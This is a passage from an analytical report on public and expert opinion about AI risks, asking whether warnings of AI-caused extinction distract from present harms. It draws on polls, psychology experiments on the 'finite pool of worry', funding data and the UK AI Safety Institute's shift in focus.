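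Lists also remind people of dangers they might not have thought of. In an older poll, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% of people thought AI was at least somewhat likely to be one, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 25% for an alien invasion. The order changed when YouGov ranked the same causes by concern instead of likelihood. In a survey described by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, gave people no list and asked them to name three possible causes of extinction by 2100. Only about 7% of American respondents and 11% of Dutch ones mentioned AI.

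The gap between 44% and 7% partly reflects different samples and questions, but it is too large to ignore. Open questions show which dangers are already on people's minds, while lists show what people think of a danger once it is mentioned. Open questions also miss dangers that people have never heard of, however serious.

### Competing with every other issue

Salience means how readily an issue comes to mind and how high people place it among their concerns. To measure it, pollsters have to ask people to weigh AI against inflation, health care and every other issue. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters nationally from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Its article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues.

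A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% did both. About 4% put AI in their top two without expecting extinction, presumably because of other dangers such as job losses. These figures are rounded and the groups are tiny, but extinction doesn't seem to be the usual reason voters rank AI that highly.

Voters who leave superintelligence out of their top two issues may still care about it. They may choose rent and medical bills because those hurt now, or because they think no politician can do anything about superintelligence. Some people who say extinction is "likely" may not have thought about it much, and might say something else if they had to act on it. Asking people what they would give up for safety helps to separate these explanations. In the Politico poll, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries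 in AI to make the systems safer, while 37% would accept the risk to keep the lead. That suggests many people are worried enough to accept a loss, although the loss would be to the country and not to them personally.

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks how much the public cares about AI could change quickly. He compares AI to abortion before 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls before the decision showed that people opposed overturning *Roe*, but not how badly doing so would hurt Republicans.

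AI ranks much higher among people's fears than among their political issues. In a spring 2026 survey by Chapman University in California, AI "harming the political process" was the third most common fear and AI hurting the economy was seventh, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year, and world war second. AI replacing people at work was further down, in the top 25. People can report several fears at once, so AI can rank third in this survey even if almost nobody considers it their top voting issue.

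These fears would be a poor guide to which risks to address first, since they don't measure how large a danger is or what anyone could do about it. Marketplace's David Brancaccio, however, suggested that they are "like a priority list" for anyone who wants to make the world better.

### Did the warnings of September change the answer?

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% said AI "could potentially threaten human survival". In June 2025, 43% told YouGov they were concerned about AI "causing the end of the human race". Some of the 30-point difference must come from the wording rather than a rise in worry, because Quinnipiac's statement is much easier to agree with. Worry was also growing long before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. YouGov's figure rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June.

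Questions that a pollster repeats word for word are a better guide. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%, so a summer of alarming news about AI agents seems not to have changed people's view of AI in their own lives.

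Worry about jobs was already high by then. A Quinnipiac University poll in March found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. A CBS News (2026) poll of about 2,000 adults from 13 to 15 May found that 65% expected the same. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, found that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

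On Pew's broader question, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in both 2023 and 2026, though the share among under-30s rose from 42% to 55%. General unease had levelled off while fear of one particular danger kept growing, so a pollster who asks only about AI in general could miss a change in what people fear.

The September polls indicate that concern about extinction was widespread after the warnings and had probably risen, but they can't show how much of the rise happened that month. To measure that, a pollster would need to have asked the same extinction question in August and again in late September. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare, and that most surveys capture a single moment.

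### Liberals and conservatives have moved apart

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to be concerned about extinction from AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the figures at 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

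The split also appears in other questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. In the May poll for CBS News, 78% of liberals and 56% of conservatives expected AI to reduce jobs. This gap is wider than the one over extinction, but a majority on each side expected losses.

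None of these polls explains why this happened, but Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) offers a clue. In late 2024, under President Biden, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, under President Trump, it was 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Overall confidence barely changed. People may be judging AI partly by who is in charge of it, which would fit the idea that group loyalty affects which dangers people notice. But liberals could also have reacted to news about AI itself, and polls of this kind can't separate the two effects.

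The parties have diverged less on what to do about AI. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. The partisan split in concern may also depend on which worries a survey includes, since Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of politics on people's overall concern across 16 AI issues.

### What researchers say when they have to choose

Researchers' answers also change with the format of the question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, all 272 experts on the panel picked the three of 24 risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by centralised power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The top figure is only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have averaged if the experts had picked at random.

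The picks also differ from the experts' severity ratings in the same exercise. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth in the picks and twentieth by severity. The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about but picked their top three from the whole list, so the researchers suggest that prominent risks outside their own field may have swayed their picks. The question also had a five-year limit, so an expert whose main fear is a superintelligence in the late 2030s had no good way to say so.

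A team at University College London asked a much larger group an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *Visions, values, voices* (2025) contains the first results, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the worries in more detail. The team emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers between 20 June and 22 July 2024 and kept 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 3,718 wrote something in reply to the question. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, putting some answers in two or three. These are some of the results.

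| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Unspecified safety fears | 1.6% |
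| Loss of human agency | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3% named existential risk, and they see this as a corrective to the attention it gets. But the figure depends on how finely they divided the answers. Adding alignment and control, superintelligent systems, unspecified safety fears and loss of human agency would bring the total to as much as 12%, slightly more than malicious use, though not all of those answers were about extinction and some may be counted in more than one category. Regrouping would also raise the total for concerns about how people use AI, since nearly a quarter of answers mentioned bad, excessive or uncritical use. Extinction doesn't come first under either grouping, but reporting "3%" or "up to 12%" would give readers very different impressions of how many people worry about it.

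The survey also included a list of possible harms taken from a 2023 survey of the British public. Researchers and the public chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

Researchers' expectations of the technology affect what they fear. Of those who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, about 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who didn't think it inevitable were more likely to name hype (10%, compared with 2%). Field found a similar division between people who see AI as a tool and people who see it as an agent.

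The survey has some weaknesses. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the responses they used came from about 4% of the people they emailed. The questionnaire was only in English, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The answers also date from two years before the Hugging Face incident, so some of those researchers may have a different main worry now.

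### Do extinction questions assume their own answer?

The best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), used a very different method. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. They asked respondents for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question.

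Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them come from the "existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks the survey was about how much to worry, and that researchers should instead analyse each risk carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions left out how extinction would happen.

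Grace replies that people ought to know whether AI researchers take the danger seriously, and that at least one survey should ask. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she adds that the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before extinction came up. About 15% of the researchers her team contacted took part. The median estimate was still 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

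These points answer the charge that worried people were overrepresented in the survey. They don't fully answer Dietterich, who objects to what the questions encourage people to think about. Respondents could enter 0%, so the questions don't strictly presuppose that AI might kill everyone, but the format could still push answers up. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses, college graduates gave a median 2% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million.

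That is 600,000 times lower, and neither number seems likely to be what people really thought. The lightning example may have lowered answers, just as a percentage scale raises them. Grace points out that only one study has found this effect, and that AI researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. She accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, and that it is unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind.

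The survey's extinction question can't show which AI risks researchers put first, because it covers only how likely they think extinction is. When Grace's team asked the same researchers to rate their concern about a list of scenarios, more than 80% were substantially or extremely concerned about misinformation, Gizmodo reported. The team also asked how much priority AI safety research should get, but defined it broadly enough to include policy research on maximising the public benefits of AI, so a researcher could want more of it without thinking about extinction.

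The two surveys are hard to reconcile. If the typical researcher puts the chance of extinction or something similar at 5%, the expected toll is up to 400 million lives, yet very few researchers name it as their main worry. Perhaps the 5% is a polite way of saying "I can't rule it out". Perhaps researchers believe the figure but think the danger is distant, or worry most about what they see at work. Because the surveys had different respondents, finding the answer requires asking the same people both questions and having them explain any mismatch.

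### What a single poll can show about a ranking

A good poll can show which of the options offered a population prefers at one time, within the limits of sampling error. A Quinnipiac University Poll of 1,316 adults, interviewed by phone in May 2026, had a margin of error of 3.4 points. A similar margin would not explain the 19-point lead that human misuse had over autonomous agents in September. Among the 272 experts, the gap between weapons and centralised power is about nine people, which is too small to show which of the two risks experts put first.

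A result is more trustworthy when it holds across question formats. Harm from people using AI ranked above harm from AI itself in both Quinnipiac's forced choice and the open answers that O'Donovan and colleagues collected, and experts most often picked weapons and cyberattacks. The results for jobs are less consistent. Jobs ranked first in the message test among Americans but below privacy in a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from 17 to 20 April 2026, in which 63% thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation (Balara, 2026).

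Even a well-designed poll cannot show which danger is largest. The public is a good source on what it fears and would give up for safety, but it has no special knowledge of how likely a machine is to escape control. Experts know more, but they disagree, and the surveys mostly measure only how worried they are.

Officials can sometimes act without settling which AI risk is most serious. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. That majority must include many people who fear human misuse most and many who fear autonomous agents most.

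## Does hearing about one AI danger make people worry less about others?

The polls show what people fear at one moment, but supporting the distraction argument requires evidence that people who become more worried about one AI danger become less worried about another. Psychologists were looking for this kind of effect long before ChatGPT, mostly in worries about climate change.

### The finite pool of worry

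The "finite pool of worry" is the hypothesis that people can only worry so much, so when worry about one threat rises, worry about others falls. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer (1991), while other writers credit Elke Weber. Linville and Fischer's own theory was that people have limited emotional resources, which would explain why they generally prefer to spread emotional events out instead of having them all at once.

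Weber (2010), in *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*, describes an experiment that tested whether worry about one risk reduces worry about others. Argentine farmers planned crops for a season and rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices. They then repeated the exercise with a forecast of bad weather. Their worry about the climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although the political situation was the same in both versions. Farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate (a correlation of about −0.5).

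This fits the hypothesis, but a farmer could give the same ratings without worrying any less about politics. A farmer who rated politics an 8 and then learned that a drought was coming might lower that rating to a 6 just to show that the drought was now the bigger problem.

Weber also cites Pew Research Center polls in which the share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in April 2008 to 35% in October 2009, after the financial crisis. Weber thinks economic worries replaced environmental ones, but also notes that belief in climate change was increasingly dividing along party lines. That division could have lowered the figure even if nobody had reached a limit on how much they could worry.

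### What COVID-19 did to worry about the climate

The pandemic was a much better test, because a frightening new threat arrived suddenly and almost everywhere. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) had reported early results from about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles.

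As COVID-19 spread, people paid less attention to climate change, but they did not worry about it less. People who became more worried about COVID-19 even tended to become more worried about the climate. Sisco and colleagues conclude that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

While some topics lost attention, tweets and news articles about the economy and unemployment became more common as those about COVID-19 did, presumably because the pandemic was putting people out of work. A new threat may therefore take attention from unrelated problems but bring it to related ones.

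Two other studies found that attention to climate change fell. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted every link Americans shared on Facebook and found that sharing of climate stories dropped by 80% in spring 2020. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%.

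Evensen and colleagues also surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. The average answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Three months into lockdown, 55% called climate change a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33% said the opposite. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry. If so, their result may not apply to AI, because most people have had far less time to form settled opinions about it.

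*COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022), however, found that this concern had fallen in Britain by the same month. It compared answers from November 2019 and June 2020 in a large panel survey. On a scale from 0 (put the economy first) to 10 (put the environment first), the average answer moved about a quarter of a point towards the economy. The share of people who named the climate or the environment as the most important issue fell by about one percentage point.

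Both British studies can be right, because Evensen and colleagues asked people to rate climate change, while Beiser-McGrath's questions made them choose the most important issue. As more people named the pandemic, fewer could name anything else, even if they were as worried about the climate as before. The pandemic also threatened many people's incomes, which is a good reason to care more about the economy whether or not people's capacity for worry is limited.

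War doesn't seem to make people worry less about the climate either. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) analysed a phone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the autumn of 2023. About 56% of those who said the war had completely changed their lives were highly worried about suffering from climate-related weather, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. The difference remained after they adjusted for age, sex and region. But they had no data from before the war, and anxious people might report both more worry about the climate and a greater effect of the war on their lives.

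Błaszczyk and Dyczek's review of earlier research found mixed results. During the pandemic, worry about the climate fell slightly in Norway and rose in several other European countries. In one set of experiments, just mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression made Europeans less supportive of climate policies than messages about the climate alone did. Supporting a policy is more like prioritizing a problem than worrying about it, so this result is closer to Beiser-McGrath's than to Evensen and colleagues'.

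### Three experiments with headlines about AI

AI's dangers all come from one technology, unlike climate change and COVID-19, which are separate problems. In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings of extinction reduce concern about AI's present harms. Study 1 included 3,000 Americans in February, Study 2 included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 included 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one study.

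In each study, one group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated possible catastrophes, present harms and benefits in up to three ways:

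- Capability: how likely it is that AI will cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the problem is to happen within ten years.
- Impact: how significant the effect would be if it did happen.

Study 1 used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that people's answers to it might combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked about likelihood and impact separately. Study 3 used all three questions.

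The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. On a ten-point version of the question, it rose by 0.31, but the evidence for that rise was weaker.

If the distraction argument is right, ratings of present harms should have fallen among people who read the extinction headlines. The table shows how those ratings changed.

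| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi listed 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many will probably produce some differences by chance, so they adjusted the P-values upwards.

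Six of the seven changes are increases, whereas the distraction argument implies decreases. Only the first change is clearly larger than chance would produce, so the headlines seem to have had little effect on ratings of present harms.

### The result that doesn't fit

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of present harms in Study 2. Its adjusted P-value of 0.051 is too close to the usual cut-off to dismiss. The fall was also not small compared with the headlines' main effect. It was nearly 5% of the length of its scale, while the rise in AI's perceived capability for catastrophe was 6% or 7%.

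Critics would also expect this kind of distraction. After reading about the end of humanity, people might still believe that biased hiring software exists, and even that it is common, but think it matters less. The Argentine farmers may have done the same when they lowered their ratings for politics.

There are three reasons not to make too much of it:

- It did not appear again in Study 3, which was larger. If we combine the two studies and give each weight according to its size, the fall is only about 0.1 on a ten-point scale.
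- People who read the extinction headlines in Study 2 also rated present harms as more likely. That rise could easily be chance, but if both changes were real, they would partly cancel out in the expected size of the harm.
- The impact question may not have worked well. In Study 3, participants gave AI's existential risks about the same impact as its present harms. Few people who thought carefully about extinction would do that, so many participants may have been using the scale loosely.

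Unlike Study 2, though, Study 3 had no British participants, and each person rated every statement rather than just one for each type of outcome. If British readers react differently, or if people compare dangers differently when they see more of them, the fall could be real in one setting and absent in the other. An exact repeat of Study 2 would be the best way to find out.

### What five headlines can't show

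Participants in the experiments had one short exposure and answered questions about it in the same session. But in September 2026, warnings of extinction were in the news for weeks. That might have made people more worried about every AI danger or tired of the whole subject, and data from 2024 can't show which.

The researchers also chose what participants read, so the experiment couldn't measure whether reading about extinction takes time away from reading about other harms. Outside an experiment, a person who spends ten minutes reading about extinction may spend ten fewer minutes reading about faulty welfare software, and people can't worry about a harm they never hear about. The pandemic studies suggest that this sort of competition for attention is real.

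Hoes and Gilardi mainly report how people rated AI's dangers, not what they did about them. They also asked about support for a petition on responsible AI development, which is closer to action. A person could keep calling discrimination a serious problem while giving all their spare time and money to a campaign against superintelligence.

Weber describes a related habit called the single action bias. People who worry about a risk often do one thing about it and then stop, as if that had settled the matter. Farmers in the early 1990s who were concerned about global warming tended to change how they farmed, change how they sold their crops or lobby the government, but hardly any did more than one. If people treat AI in the same way, someone who signs a petition against superintelligence may ignore a later one about deepfakes, even if they are as worried about deepfakes as before.

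Hoes and Gilardi's main analysis also doesn't test the reverse effect, whether talk of present harms makes extinction seem less urgent. The result could be different, because a frightening story about extinction might make all of AI look worse, while a story about a faulty chatbot might make AI look too clumsy to take over the world.

Even so, these experiments are the most direct evidence on whether extinction warnings distract the public from other AI risks, and they suggest that the warnings don't. When the article came out, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who regards AI as a normal technology, said he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He treated the effect on public opinion and the effect on campaign groups that influence policy as separate concerns, and thought neither fear had come true.

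### Do people who fear one AI danger fear the others?

If people had a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers, those who worried most about superintelligence might worry least about scams. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, examined how such worries are related. In October 2025, 403 people in the United States rated their concern about 16 AI dangers from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The dangers included job losses, misinformation, autonomous weapons, romantic relationships with chatbots, superintelligence and the possible suffering of AI systems themselves.

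People who worried more about one AI risk tended to worry more about the others, so someone very worried about superintelligence was more likely than average to be very worried about bias too. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns behind many answers, found one general level of concern about AI that accounted for about half of the variation. This doesn't fit the stereotype of two opposed camps, but that stereotype describes researchers and campaigners, who may well differ from the public.

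The correlation of 0.48 is only moderate, with one worry accounting for just under a quarter of the variation in another. Some of the correlation may arise because participants rated 16 dangers in a row on the same scale, and some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question.

In Hoes and Gilardi's factor analysis, worries about existential and immediate risks formed two separate groups. This doesn't rule out a single general concern, because people who worry more about one group of risks can still worry more about the other. The 16-item list also included few dangers like extinction, so its general factor mostly reflects the correlation among worries about present and near-term dangers.

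The study also can't rule out a finite pool of worry, because some people may have larger pools than others. Suppose Ana has 30 units of worry and Ben has 15, and each spreads them equally over jobs, scams and superintelligence. Ana has 10 for each danger and Ben has 5, so Ana worries more about all three. If news about layoffs raises Ana's worry about jobs to 14 and her total stays at 30, her other two worries must fall to 8 each. A survey of many people like Ana and Ben would still find that those who worry more about one danger tend to worry more about the others, even though a rise in one worry lowers the others within each person.

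To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change one worry and measure the effect on the others, as Hoes and Gilardi did, or follow the same people over time, as Sisco and colleagues did. Travis M.'s data might also allow a rough test. Participants saw the 16 dangers in random order, so if people have a limited amount of worry, dangers should get lower ratings when they appear near the end.

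Travis M. ran one experiment within the survey. About half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each danger, and the rest also read a longer description with examples, such as scammers cloning a child's voice to ask a parent for money. The longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 on the scale of 0 to 4, which could be chance. This makes it look less harmful if reading about one danger takes time away from reading about others, since missing a few paragraphs about a danger should barely lower concern about it. Missing months of news stories could matter more, and people who had never heard of a danger would still lose something, but three-quarters of these participants said they knew at least a moderate amount about AI.

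### An hour with the case for extinction

A lecture gives people far more information than five headlines do. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that language models may understand human values better than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

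For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third raised their estimates, 7% lowered them and the rest did not change theirs.

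People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about these arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, though two people are too few to show a pattern. Evensen and colleagues similarly suggest, about climate change, that opinions become harder to change as people get used to a subject.

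These people had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, so they were already much more worried than the public. The survey had no comparison group, and some attendees may have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. The survey shows that an hour of argument can make people in a sympathetic audience more worried about extinction, but not how long the worry lasts.

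The survey can't show whether participants' other worries about AI fell, because it didn't ask about them. The closest question was whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%, but, as in other polls that used the statement, people could agree without giving any other concern lower priority. A few more questions about jobs, fraud and discrimination, asked before and after the event, would have made it a useful test of distraction, with much stronger exposure than reading five headlines.

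### Rivals or companions?

People who come to worry more about one AI danger seem to worry more about others too, or at least no less. Reading about extinction raised fear of catastrophe without consistently lowering concern about present harms. Even the pandemic, a far bigger shock than any headline, mostly left worry about the climate intact. The strongest reason to expect the same pattern with AI dangers is that they share a cause. People who learn that AI companies can't fully control their systems have a reason to worry about both superintelligence and the software that decides whether they get a loan. Concern about present harms rose slightly in Study 1, which fits this explanation, although Study 3 gave it only weak support.

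Worries do compete when people have to choose the most important one or decide what to read. British people's concern about the climate held up during the pandemic, but fewer of them called it the most important issue, and people talked about it far less online. AI's dangers could compete in the same way for voters' priority and readers' time, even if nobody becomes less afraid of any of them.

So the distraction argument is weak as a claim about public worry, because the two causes don't compete for a limited supply of worry. It is stronger as a claim about attention, which does seem to be limited. But the attention that extinction gains may not come from other AI dangers. News about unemployment rose during the pandemic, which shows that related subjects can gain attention together.

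A better experiment would show people stories about extinction for several weeks instead of a few minutes, and let them choose what else to read. At the end, the researchers could give each person $20 to keep or divide among charities working on different AI dangers. If people who had read about extinction gave less to charities that fight fraud or discrimination than people who hadn't, that would show the stories had distracted them from those harms, even if they said they were as worried about them as before.

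## Does attention to one AI risk take money, researchers or laws from another?

Institutions may neglect one danger to deal with another, even if individuals don't. People who read about extinction seem to keep worrying about discrimination. But in any one year a ministry has a fixed budget, a fixed number of trained staff and a limited share of parliament's time, so extra work on one danger usually leaves less for something else.

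A government alarmed about one AI risk can hire people or set up a new agency over several years, which may also help work on other risks. One cause can gain while another loses for unrelated reasons. To tell whether one cause took resources from the other, we need to know whether they drew on the same budget, whether the loss followed the gain, and whether a third event could explain both.

### Five kinds of evidence from 2023

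In late 2023, an AI governance researcher looked for signs that the year's extinction warnings had hurt work on present harms. The researcher admitted to being closer to those who gave the warnings than to their critics.

On policy, the main evidence against the distraction argument was again President Biden's executive order, which covered present harms even though it came five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on workers' rights, privacy and deepfakes. The Bletchley Park summit fitted the distraction argument better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The UK government had said beforehand that it didn't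 mean to minimise bias or misinformation, but thought existing international processes could deal with them best.

Google searches for present harms, and for the people and groups who campaign on them, mostly held steady or rose after the warnings. Interest in AI as a whole was also rising, so the researcher used a statistical model to separate its effect from that of interest in extinction. Among 14 topics, interest in extinction seemed to reduce searches for two ("copyright" and "AI ethics") and increase searches for two others (Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League). The effect on the other ten was too small to distinguish from zero. Copyright had the largest fall, but many people who search for copyright aren't thinking about AI. The model also assumed that nothing else influenced both searches for extinction and searches for these topics, which is unlikely.

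Critics who emphasise present harms didn't lose their audience on Twitter either. Their follower counts grew at least as fast as before, and those of Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, jumped suddenly. Journalists who report a warning often want somebody to dispute it, so the extinction stories may have given these critics more publicity.

Their organisations also seemed to find it no harder to raise money. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It gave Timnit Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms.

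The comparison with environmentalism was the least conclusive. Environmentalists rarely call climate change a distraction from present pollution, but the researcher thought this was because hardly any of them doubt that climate change matters. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, so losing attention to climate change could do a lot of harm. The share of deaths linked to it has fallen over three decades, though not in poorer countries, and might have fallen faster if climate change had received less attention.

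The researcher concluded that extinction warnings had probably not taken attention or resources from present harms so far. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2023, but some of that evidence is now out of date. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the best example of a policy that covered both kinds of risk. Present harms lost protection as a result, but nobody attributes his decision to worry about extinction. The search and follower data also end long before the warnings of September 2026. If only a very large burst of attention displaces other causes, the one in 2023 may have been too small to show it.

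The evidence on grants is limited because it covers separate budgets, which can grow at the same time. Ford is a major funder of work on present harms, while much of the money for research on extinction came from other donors, such as Open Philanthropy. A better test would check whether donors that fund both causes cut their grants for present harms as they increased their grants for research on extinction.

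### Why did Britain's AI institute drop bias?

The clearest case of an institution dropping an AI risk comes from Britain. The government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, as the Bletchley Park summit ended. According to its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to people losing control of AI completely. A few months later the institute hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts.

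On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns and said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

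Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the institute had invited grant applications on how AI might reinforce bias or manipulate public opinion, which is hard to reconcile with those statements.

The institute took on bias in November 2023, at the end of a year of extinction warnings, and dropped it 15 months later, when governments were losing interest in AI safety. If concern about extinction had pushed bias out, we would expect the institute to have dropped it when that concern was at its height. The institute might not have existed without the warnings, so at first the warnings probably brought money to research on bias.

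American influence is a more plausible cause. In the week of the renaming, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration from an AI summit in Paris, and Meyer thinks the institute's new mission was part of a strategy of aligning with Trump. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Rachovitsa, 2025) describes what followed. In June, the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials told scientists who worked with the centre to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills they expected of members. The British institute stopped using phrases such as "societal impacts" and "unequal outcomes" in its public material.

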